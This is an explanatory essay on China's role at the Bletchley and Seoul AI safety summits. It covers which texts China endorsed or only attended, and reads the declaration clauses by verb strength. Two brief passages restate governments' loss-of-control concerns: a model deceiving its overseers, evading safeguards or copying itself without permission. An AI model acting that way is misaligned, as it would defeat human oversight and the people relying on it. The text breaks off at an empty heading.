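# China at the international AI safety summits: what endorsing or attending a non-binding statement commits a state to

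## The AI safety summits and the kinds of document they produced

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence. China took part in the first two. At Bletchley Park in England, on 1 November 2023, it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration together with 27 other countries and the European Union. In Seoul, on 22 May 2024, it attended the ministers' session but did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to. A state attends by taking part in a session, and endorses a text by letting itself be listed among those that agree to it. The press usually calls endorsement "signing", even when nobody physically signs the text.

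Later accounts often confuse attending a summit with endorsing its statement. For instance, Tae Yeon Eom wrote in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. The statement's first line, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the ministers' countries, and China is not among them. The confusion probably comes partly from Bletchley. The title of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) equates attending with agreeing, and the list of countries at the end of the text is headed "The countries represented were". Readers could correctly infer endorsement from attendance at Bletchley, but not at Seoul.

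### Frontier AI, and why China's presence matters

The summits began with frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The Bletchley definition also includes some narrower systems that could do similar harm. It sets no threshold for size or test scores, so a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 no longer is, and a developer can drop out of the category only because its rivals have moved ahead.

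Governments were particularly worried about misuse and loss of human control. Misuse is when somebody deliberately uses a capable model to cause harm, for example to help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Loss of control is when a model acts against the intentions of the people running it. The ministers in Seoul gave the examples of a model deceiving its overseers, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

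Neither kind of harm need stay in the country where the model was built, so an understanding that excludes a country with leading developers misses much of the risk. The UK government already counted a Chinese firm, Zhipu.ai, among the leading companies at Seoul. For 2026, the best evidence of China's standing is how the US government behaves. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would develop ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. A government has little reason to seek this from a country whose models are far behind, so the talks suggest that US officials think Chinese systems are close enough to the frontier to be dangerous. The talks don't show how far behind Chinese systems are, and officials could also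 want a channel for other reasons, such as avoiding a misunderstanding in a crisis. The talks had also produced little by mid-November. In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational.

### The series so far

| Summit | Host | Date | Stated purpose or theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI |
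| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France | February 2025 | A wider agenda, with safety as one topic among several |
| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 16–21 February 2026 | "People, Planet and Progress" |
| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

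The Bletchley summit had the narrowest agenda. The UK brought together about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society and set five objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, measures for individual organisations to take, joint safety research, and a showcase of how safe AI could be used for good. The summit also launched a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report.

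After Bletchley, the summits' agenda widened. Seoul was a "mini summit", where leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts put innovation and inclusivity beside safety on the agenda, and critics objected that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, agreed that the criticism had some merit but still considered the meeting a success. French officials told them that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. In New Delhi, one of the seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

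This drift matters when comparing a state's signatures across the years. Endorsing a text about development and access to AI is different from endorsing one about catastrophic risk from frontier models, even if both texts came from "the AI summit".

The direction of the Geneva summit in June 2027 is not yet settled. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, and deliberately leaves the framework open. Swiss officials told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they chose the plain name to fit ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Federal Councillor Albert Rosti wants the summit to lead to stable processes for international dialogue. Some Swiss politicians want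 more, including Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament. He argued in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column that the summit must produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and dangerous biological agents, and independent capacity to test models. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

### Who speaks in each kind of document

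A single summit can produce half a dozen documents in two days, and news reports tend to call all of them agreements. It helps to identify who is making the statement in each document, because only they can fairly be held to it.

In a declaration or ministerial statement, the speakers are the listed states. The Seoul Ministerial Statement begins "We, the Ministers of", followed by the list of countries, and each later "we recognize" or "we plan" refers to them. Every listed state is answerable for having agreed to the whole text, including clauses its own delegation may have disliked. It answers to the other listed states and to its own public, since the texts create no body to hear complaints. A state that is not listed is not answerable for any of the text, even if its minister attended and spoke.

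The documents can also differ in the rank of the people who agreed them. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, while ministers from a much larger group agreed the Ministerial Statement the next day. Countries can also join a declaration after the summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, so a count of endorsing countries needs a date.

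The host issues a **chair's statement** on its own authority. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes what participants discussed, mostly without naming them. Some of the views it records went well beyond the Declaration. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal or regulatory footing. The summary also records a suggestion that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until it is shown to be safe.

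This evidence doesn't justify attributing either idea to China or any other participant. The UK is responsible for the fairness of its summary, and it openly included some of its own priorities. A chair's summary is decent evidence of what participants discussed, but it doesn't reliably show what any particular state accepted.

One document from Bletchley falls between these two kinds. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is titled a chair's statement, but it names the governments and companies in a session on 2 November and sets out what those governments planned to do about testing new models before and after release. Ten countries and the European Union were named, but China was not. Because the participants did not issue the text themselves, it is a little weaker as evidence against any one of them than a declaration would be, but much stronger than an anonymous summary.

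**Statements of intent among a smaller group.** In Seoul, the leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union issued a statement, this time in their own names. They annexed this Statement of Intent, on the science of AI safety, to the Seoul Declaration. In it they acknowledged the Bletchley testing session and set out a shared ambition to build an international network, mainly of AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Allen and Adamson counted this among the summit's substantive results.

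A small group can be more specific than a large one because its members tend to have similar institutions and to trust each other with sensitive information. Only the members are accountable for the plan. China is outside the group, so it neither promised to cooperate with the network nor gained a claim to join it.

A document's title does not reliably show what kind of text it is. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, on the security of AI supply chains. It came from outside the summit series and had far fewer signatories than the Bletchley Declaration, which began with 28 countries and the European Union. Asked about the San Francisco text, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. She was objecting to the exclusion of other countries, which the title "declaration" did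 not address.

**Voluntary company commitments.** On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The companies are answerable for these promises, and the governments did not guarantee compliance by announcing them. The leaders used one of the weakest verbs in diplomacy when they wrote in the Seoul Declaration that they "note" the commitments.

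Zhipu.ai was the one Chinese company among the 16 signatories, and a company's promise does not bind its government or represent its position. This is another likely source of confusion about whether China signed, because the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the signatories as technology companies from across the globe, including China. The list of companies, like Bletchley's list, has since grown, with further organisations joining by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

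### Why hosts choose non-binding texts

None of the hosts set out to conclude a treaty, which is a written agreement between states governed by international law.

A treaty takes longer to conclude than a non-binding declaration. Negotiators have to settle wording that lawyers may later argue over, and after signing, each state usually has to ratify the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound by it, often once its parliament has approved. The UK announced its plan for a summit in June 2023, and 28 countries had endorsed the summit's declaration by 1 November. At the same summit, several governments welcomed the Council of Europe's work on the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which was still being negotiated.

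The statements are also easier to join because they don't need ratification. A minister can agree on the spot, and a country like New Zealand can add its name later without renegotiating the text.

The United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and the European Union all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, though their legal systems and attitudes to regulation have little in common. They could all accept a text that said "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It seems unlikely that a binding agreement would have attracted the same group within five months, though nobody at Bletchley tested this.

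Frontier AI also changes quickly. A treaty that fixed its obligations to the models of 2023 would soon have been out of date, but governments can replace a political text at the next summit. The UK made a similar point in its Chair's Summary, writing that the Declaration's ambitions "cannot be rooted in a single moment".

The non-binding form has considerable drawbacks. If an endorsing state does nothing, the others have no legal remedy and no agreed procedure for finding out. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "depending on their circumstances" make a statement easier for every state to endorse, but they also give each state a way to avoid acting on it. Eom complained that the Seoul commitments lacked clear regulatory targets or criteria for assessing safety. Ministers at Seoul postponed the hardest question, the level at which a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals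 ready before the Paris summit.

Softening a statement makes it easier for states to endorse, but makes their endorsement less informative about what they will do. In February 2025 about 60 countries adopted the joint declaration in Paris, but, as Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reported, the United States and the United Kingdom stayed out. Governments evidently think that endorsing even a non-binding text means giving something up, since otherwise one would expect all of them to sign.

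## Establishing what China attended and what it endorsed

Governments treat endorsement as a concession, so it matters which texts China endorsed and which meetings its officials only attended. The best evidence of endorsement is the list of states in the text itself, because every other state on the list could see it and had reason to object to a false entry. For attendance, the best sources are the host's programme and participant list, followed by other governments' reports of their own delegates' trips and the state's own readout (its account of the meeting afterwards). Press reports come last, although sometimes only a journalist has put the awkward question to the government concerned.

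These records have predictable faults. The UK published its Bletchley programme on 16 October 2023 and last updated its attendee list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so both show what the UK planned. A government's readout covers what it wants its own public to hear. Reporters on deadline sometimes count the European Union as a country, or write "the summit" when they mean one session of it. These faults don't matter much for China's first day at Bletchley, because the records agree, but it is harder to establish what China did on the second day and at Seoul.

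### The first day at Bletchley

The evidence that China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration is about as strong as it can be for a text without signatures. China appears in the declaration's alphabetical list of countries, between Chile and the European Union, though the heading describes them only as "represented", which could mean they were merely present. But in a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) counted the United States and China among the nations that had reached the agreement. The next day, the state-run Global Times published *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), a headline that seems unlikely if Beijing had thought it was only attending.

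The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation. The Mainstream's *China's Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit*, relaying other media, adds that he was accompanied by foreign ministry officials and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the host's list of confirmed attendees, partly confirms this. It lists China among 27 governments, and the Academy, Alibaba and Tencent separately as organisations. It also lists Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Of these attendees, only Wu and the other officials could speak for the Chinese state.

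Wu spoke in the opening plenary. According to the programme (*AI Safety Summit*, the same main title as the UK government's 2023 attendee list), the UK technology secretary would open the session and "nations at the frontier of AI development" would then comment. So the UK seems to have given China one of the places it reserved for leading AI countries. A photograph with NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* shows US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the UK's Michelle Donelan listening to Wu.

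He told the plenary that China was willing to talk to all sides about AI regulation and to help create a global governance framework, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The fullest account of the Chinese position is *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, which the state news agency Xinhua published on 1 November. The delegation called for stronger control of technological risks, for cooperation based on "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit", and for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI. It also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier.

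Xinhua's dispatch does not mention the Bletchley Declaration, so someone who relied only on the state's own readout would learn that China attended and spoke, but not that it endorsed anything. The omission probably means little, since the dispatch dates from the day the Declaration came out and Global Times reported the endorsement a day later. Still, it shows why a readout is poor evidence of what a state did not do.

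After the plenary, participants split into eight roundtables, four at a time. Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation joined discussions on AI safety, without specifying which. The UK government's record of that day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), names only the person who chaired each one. One chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was Chinese. He led the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI capability. His group said, among other things, that developers must test new frontier models rigorously in secure conditions, and that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. Because the group was a mix of officials, companies and researchers, these views can't be quoted as Beijing's position.

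### Two meetings at once on 2 November

On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was due to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her counterparts from other countries to agree next steps. Most of the confusion about China's part in the second day comes from treating these two meetings as one.

Sunak's track produced the chair's statement on safety testing, in which the UK government named Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also named ten companies, none of them Chinese. The governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators examine frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and share results with other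 countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution.

China was not part of this plan, but it is unclear whether it had turned the plan down. Wu did not appear at any public event on 2 November and was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. At a news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day, and Sunak did not answer directly. On 3 November, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

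The headline of that Reuters story places Wu in the leaders' meeting, but the ministry claimed only that he attended a ministerial one. He was most likely in Donelan's track. The National (2023) previewed the first of Sunak's sessions and listed the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, but did not mention China. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), issued by the leaders who met at Seoul six months later, calls the testing meeting the "Bletchley Leaders' Session". *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) lists two second-day roundtables on future collaboration that Donelan chaired or co-chaired, which would have suited a vice minister of science. None of these records shows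 which sessions Wu attended, so his place in Donelan's track is an inference.

It is more likely that the UK left China out of the testing session than that China declined to join. Reuters wrote that China "did not agree" to the testing proposal, which implies that China had been asked, and that the science ministry declined to explain why. But on 1 November, before the session, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also suggested that protocol could have played a part, because Wu was junior to the others at the top table. British lawmakers had criticised the decision to invite China to the summit at all, which gave the government a reason to keep Wu out of the pictures.

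The UK's Chair's Summary distinguishes these groups, attributing the Declaration to "countries attending" and the testing plan to "a number of countries". The UK also wrote that "all countries in attendance" welcomed Bengio's planned scientific report. If that is accurate, China was among them. One of Donelan's roundtables did discuss the report and concluded that countries should nominate members to its advisory panel. However, the summary is the host's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the Declaration's list.

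A week later, the UK was less careful in a statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ministers reported that "an unprecedented range of attendees agreed a raft of measures" and listed the testing agreement first. They attributed the testing plan to "participating countries" only further down. A reader who stopped at the list could easily credit China with an agreement on testing that it never made.

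### Seoul: present on the second day only

Sunak and South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the Seoul summit's online leaders' session on 21 May 2024. The session had the same eleven members as the Bletchley testing session, and the UK government listed them as the signatories of the Seoul Declaration. Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave the same list, calling them the "participating countries" and not including China. The hosts had planned the session for a limited number of participants, and there is no public sign that they invited China, so its absence from the Declaration is very weak evidence of what Beijing thought of the text.

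The ministers' session on 22 May is the more informative case because China attended it. The clearest single record comes from a third government, Japan. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), a short account of the Japanese delegate's trip published by his ministry, lists the main participants separately from the governments that adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China is among the 19 governments in the first list but is not in the second. Japan had no obvious motive to overstate or understate China's involvement.

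China also appears in the host's list of participants, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK updated this list in June 2024, three weeks after the summit, so it is better evidence of who came than the Bletchley list was. In its closing press release, the UK government left China out of the list of signatories but said that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), from MLex, a news service for regulatory lawyers, also reported on the day that China was present at the ministerial meetings but not part of the agreements.

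Much less is known about who represented China. The UK mentioned representatives of government, civil society, academia and top companies without naming anyone. The participants list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent, but identifies the government only as "China". There appears to be no public Chinese readout of the session like the one Xinhua published from Bletchley, so the delegation head's name, rank and remarks remain unknown.

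The ministers' session had a published agenda, and the UK's description suggests that China took part in at least the first half. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the opening session covered the work of national AI safety institutes, risks from current and near-future frontier models, and the interim version of Bengio's report. The second session was broader and covered energy use, effects on jobs, disinformation and bias.

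The numbers in circulation for this meeting look contradictory:

- The programme promised representatives of 30 countries, but it described them as the countries participating in the International AI Safety Report, so the figure probably reflects that project's membership and not a headcount.
- The UK's participants list has 20 governments. It covers both days, and the one government on it that Japan did not list for the ministers' session is Italy, which was in the leaders' session.
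- South Korean press reported 19 countries at the ministers' session, in The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. The newspaper named China, but it also put the European Union among the "countries".
- The Ministerial Statement has 27 countries and the European Union. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) made this "28 countries and international organizations".

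Attendance is also harder to count because, as CSIS pointed out, South Korea held an AI Global Forum at the same time and place, with mostly the same participants. A delegate seen in the building was therefore not necessarily in the ministers' session. The UK and Japanese accounts rule out this problem for China.

None of these differences affects China's position, but it is puzzling that at least eight of the states that endorsed the Statement are not on the host's list of participants.

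### What the lists look like side by side

The Bletchley Declaration originally listed 28 countries, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement lists 27. Twenty-five countries are on both lists. Brazil, China and Ireland are on the original Bletchley list but not the Seoul one, while Mexico and New Zealand are only on the Seoul list. Checking the participant lists for the two summits as well gives a better idea of what happened in each case.

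| Country | On the UK's Bletchley attendee list | In the Bletchley Declaration | On the UK's Seoul participants list | In the Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | Yes | Not at first; joined October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chile | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

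The remaining 19 countries are on all four lists, except that the UK, as host, left itself off the Bletchley attendee list.

China is the only government on the Seoul participants list that is missing from the Statement. Brazil and Ireland are missing from both, and it would be tempting to explain their absence from the text by their absence from the meeting. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Mexico, Chile, Kenya and five others seem to have endorsed the Statement without taking part. Perhaps their capitals approved the text by correspondence, or an embassy sent somebody whom the UK did not list. Nor is Ireland's absence good evidence that it objected, given that it belongs to the European Union, which did endorse. (The EU's endorsement does not add Ireland to the list of countries, all the same.)

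A state can attend a summit without endorsing its statement, as China did, and can apparently endorse the statement without attending. The same was true of companies at Seoul. Tencent is on the participants list but did not sign the companies' safety commitments, while Zhipu.ai signed them but is not on the list.

New Zealand is the most useful example of why a country's absence from a statement does not necessarily mean refusal. The UK listed it as a confirmed attendee at Bletchley, but the Declaration did not include it when it was published. New Zealand may have cancelled at the last minute, since the attendee list predates the summit. It endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024 and joined the Bletchley Declaration that October, so its original absence did not reflect lasting opposition to the text.

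### Why China is missing from the Seoul Statement

Neither China nor either of the hosts appears to have given an official reason for China's absence from the list. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, wrote that China took part in the talks but "did not sign", which is true but easily read as a decision. Trivium China, a China consultancy, went further with its headline, *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). China may have held back, but that is an interpretation of the same two facts, that it attended and that it is not on the list. Every explanation below is also conjecture.

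China may have disliked what the ministers agreed to work on, which was shared thresholds for severe risk and guidelines for testing. A government that guards its own developers closely might not want other countries involved in either. China's absence from the testing plan at Bletchley is sometimes cited as further evidence, but it adds little if the UK had kept China out of that session, as seems likely.

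Another possibility is that China objected to where the text came from. MLex described the Ministerial Statement as implementing the themes of the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders had agreed without China. At Bletchley, Wu's delegation had asked for a mechanism "with universal participation", whereas this text followed from a leaders' session with eleven members. However, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Rwanda had also been outside the leaders' group and still endorsed the Statement, so China would have to have minded its exclusion more than they did. That isn't far-fetched, given that China had spoken in the opening plenary six months earlier, but there is no direct evidence for it.

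The rank of China's representative is a weaker explanation for why China did not endorse the Statement. The Statement is in the name of ministers, and China may have sent someone too junior to commit the government. But Japan endorsed it after sending a parliamentary vice-minister, and so did states that sent nobody, as far as the participants list shows. Endorsement depended on approval from the capital. Beijing may not have finished clearing the text in time, although a government can still join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

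Finally, the hosts may never have asked China to endorse. The UK had already held one session without China at Bletchley, and it could have circulated the Seoul text only to governments it expected to agree. This is somewhat less plausible for the ministers' session, where the hosts collected endorsements from a broad group that included states not on their participants list, so leaving out a government that attended would have been a pointed choice. The UK's closing remark that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work" doesn't settle whether China was asked, since a host would also write that after a polite refusal.

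It seems only slightly more plausible than the other explanations that China objected to the text's origins, and perhaps was also uneasy about thresholds. It would help most to know whether the hosts sent China a draft before 22 May and what, if anything, China replied.

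## Reading the two texts clause by clause

The Bletchley and Seoul texts both mix promises with observations and requests to companies, so working out what China took on at Bletchley, and what it stayed out of at Seoul, requires reading them clause by clause. In the Bletchley Declaration, for instance, the countries state that AI poses significant risks, encourage developers to be open about how they will manage those risks, and resolve to support a research network. Only the last of these is an undertaking, meaning a clause in which the endorsing states say they will do something themselves.

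### Sorting the clauses

The same five questions work for any clause in a summit text:

1. Who is to act: the endorsing states, or somebody else, such as a developer?
2. What is the verb? "We resolve to" introduces future conduct, while "we recognise" introduces an opinion.
3. What are they to do, and is it specific enough that one would know it on seeing it?
4. By when?
5. Could an outsider tell whether a state had done it?

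The first two answers show whether a clause is an undertaking. The other three show how strong the undertaking is, since a state can hardly break a promise that has no date and no visible result. It also helps to underline qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and check which word they qualify.

Researchers at the University of Toronto use a similar method to check whether governments keep the promises they make at G7 and G20 summits. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a sentence as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if the members themselves are to act ("we-ness"). Under the approach in Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (2000), for example, leaders make a commitment when they reaffirm a commitment to strengthen the world trading system, but not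 when they only recognise the importance of strengthening it. She rated a commitment as more ambitious if it included the means and a date as well as the goal.

The main verbs in the two AI texts, from weakest to strongest, are roughly these:

| Verb | What a state does by using it | How the Toronto coders treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Note, welcome, look forward to | Registers that something exists or is coming | Not a commitment |
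| Recognise, acknowledge, affirm | Accepts that something is true, important or necessary | "Recognize the importance" and "reaffirm the need for" are not commitments |
| Encourage | Asks somebody to act | Sometimes a commitment, mainly if the members control whoever is to act |
| Plan | Says what it expects to do itself | Not on their list, but "intend to" is a commitment |
| Resolve | Declares a decision to do something | Not on their list, but "are determined to" is a commitment |
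| Commit | Pledges to do something | A commitment |

The positions of "plan" and "resolve" are judgements based on the words closest to them in meaning, and any such scale is partly conventional. In 2000 Juricevic listed "urge" among the words typical of commitments, whereas the 2026 manual lists it among those that create no commitment. Climate negotiators rank "request" above "urge", although "urge" is stronger in ordinary English, as a former European Union negotiator explained in PBS's *Climate diplomats decide wording and the world*. The University of Bath's *Decoding UNFCCC Language* (2025), a guide to the wording of UN climate talks, describes even "commit to" as showing intention without being legally binding. The scale therefore measures political firmness, and legal force needs a separate test.

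There is some evidence that firm wording matters. According to the Global Governance Program, John Kirton and Jessica Rapson coded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments in 2020 and found that verb strength predicted compliance better than anything else they tried. The effect may be modest, though. For 20 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit, the manual gives average compliance of 78% for the strongly worded ones. The weakly worded ones averaged about 70%, which the manual reports as 35% because Kirton halved it as a penalty for low ambition. Governments may also choose strong verbs for things they already intend to do, in which case the verb would predict their behaviour without causing it.

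### What the countries undertook at Bletchley

In the Bletchley Declaration the countries used "resolve" four times and "commit" not once. (The word "commitment" does appear on the UK government's page, but only in a later note about New Zealand joining.)

The two items on what the countries call "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" are the hardest clauses to classify. The agenda "will focus on" these items, and "will" normally signals an undertaking. However, the Toronto coders exclude sentences that only set priorities. The items seem to fall in between, because the countries described the work as their own without promising any particular piece of it.

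One item in the Declaration is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. If a country nominated somebody to the panel advising Bengio's scientific report, an outsider could see that as one sign of good faith. But the Declaration doesn't mention that report, so a country that nominated nobody would not have broken this commitment.

The other item is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" means that each country makes its own. The countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The clause sets no date, and a government with almost any rules on AI could claim to have done this already. Endorsing it does make it awkward to argue that frontier AI needs no public policy at all, but probably few of the governments at Bletchley were inclined to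 argue that.

The four sentences with "resolve" contain promises, though of uneven quality. The promise to work together towards "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI" is too broad to check. The promise to continue a global dialogue and safety research requires little more than the countries were already doing.

In a third promise, the countries resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, and to broaden it to further countries, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on its risks. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the Declaration, and here it qualifies only "act". So the countries promised without reservation to study the risks together, but kept discretion over whether to act on them.

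The remaining one is the promise to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The network "encompasses and complements" existing collaboration, including between just two countries, so a state could keep the promise by continuing research partnerships it already had, without joining a new organisation. The sentence was probably more useful to China as something to quote at others. Six months later, eleven leaders set out their ambition for a network "among key partners" in the Seoul Statement of Intent, which the UK government published, and China could fairly have asked how that fitted with "internationally inclusive".

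Finally, the countries wrote that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". This is the only future date in the Declaration, and anyone could check whether they met, but "look forward to" is one of the weakest verbs in the text. The next meeting had also already been arranged. The UK government announced the same day, in the press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), that South Korea would co-host a small summit within six months and that France would host a full one in a year.

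### Who is responsible for safety testing

In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries treated testing frontier models as part of developers' responsibility for safety and did not agree to test the models themselves. In the main sentence on testing, which begins "We affirm", they said that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluations. In the next sentence they encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The countries therefore expressed an opinion about developers' responsibilities and made a request. A state that built frontier models would also be a developer, but the countries did not mention that case.

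The countries mention testing once more, in the agenda item on national policies, where they list "tools for safety testing" and "developing relevant public sector capability". This is the nearest the Declaration comes to giving governments a role in testing. A state could do everything on this list by paying for the tools and hiring the staff, without testing any models.

The chair's statement on safety testing, issued the following day, is much more demanding, but it does not name China. In it, according to the UK government's record, governments recognised a role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Anyone who wanted to hold China to a promise about testing could quote only the Bletchley Declaration's remarks on tools and capability.

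### What the ministers added in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) says much more about the role of governments in the six numbered paragraphs of its safety section.

In paragraph 1.2 they recognised "our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. They also recognised an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations, and acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds for severe risk. All three sentences fail the verb test, because recognising a role is not the same as promising to perform it. They still count for more than an ordinary "recognise", because the role is the speakers' own. A government that later denied having any role in promoting external evaluations of frontier models would be contradicting its own minister.

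The sentence on evaluations is a weaker version of the one in the Bletchley chair's statement. It replaces "seeing that" evaluations happen with "promoting" them, drops the reference to testing before and after deployment, and covers only models that could pose severe risks. But far more governments agreed to it, and they did so in their own names. The sentence on frameworks covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out any that a company or an army keeps to itself.

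Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 describe what a severe risk might be. In 1.3 the ministers recognised that a model could pose one if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, "in accordance with each state’s obligations", so they took on no new obligations. Paragraph 1.4 covers models that evade human oversight, for instance by deception or self-replication. In it the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agentic models (models that carry out tasks with some independence), including by working with developers on safeguards. Neither paragraph contains an undertaking, but both give examples of severe risk that could help anyone who later tries to set a threshold. The examples do not include cyberattacks, although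 the Bletchley countries had named cybersecurity as a special concern.

Paragraph 1.6 does contain an undertaking. Through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", the ministers plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. An evaluation dataset is a set of questions or tasks for testing what a model can do. This plan is slightly firmer than what their leaders had written the day before, which was only that the steps they took "may include" exchanging evaluations and data sets. But paragraph 1.6 has no deadline, and "as appropriate" lets a state share nothing if it sees fit. Outsiders could check for published guidelines, but probably not for datasets that two institutes exchanged privately.

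The ministers did use stronger language elsewhere. "We are committed" occurs four times in the Statement, twice on innovation and twice on inclusivity, but never on safety. These commitments are vague. Almost any government could claim, for example, to be "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation". The ministers seem to have been willing to use their strongest verb where it required the least of them, so counting verbs alone would mislead a reader about which parts of the Statement mattered.

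### The deadline in paragraph W3

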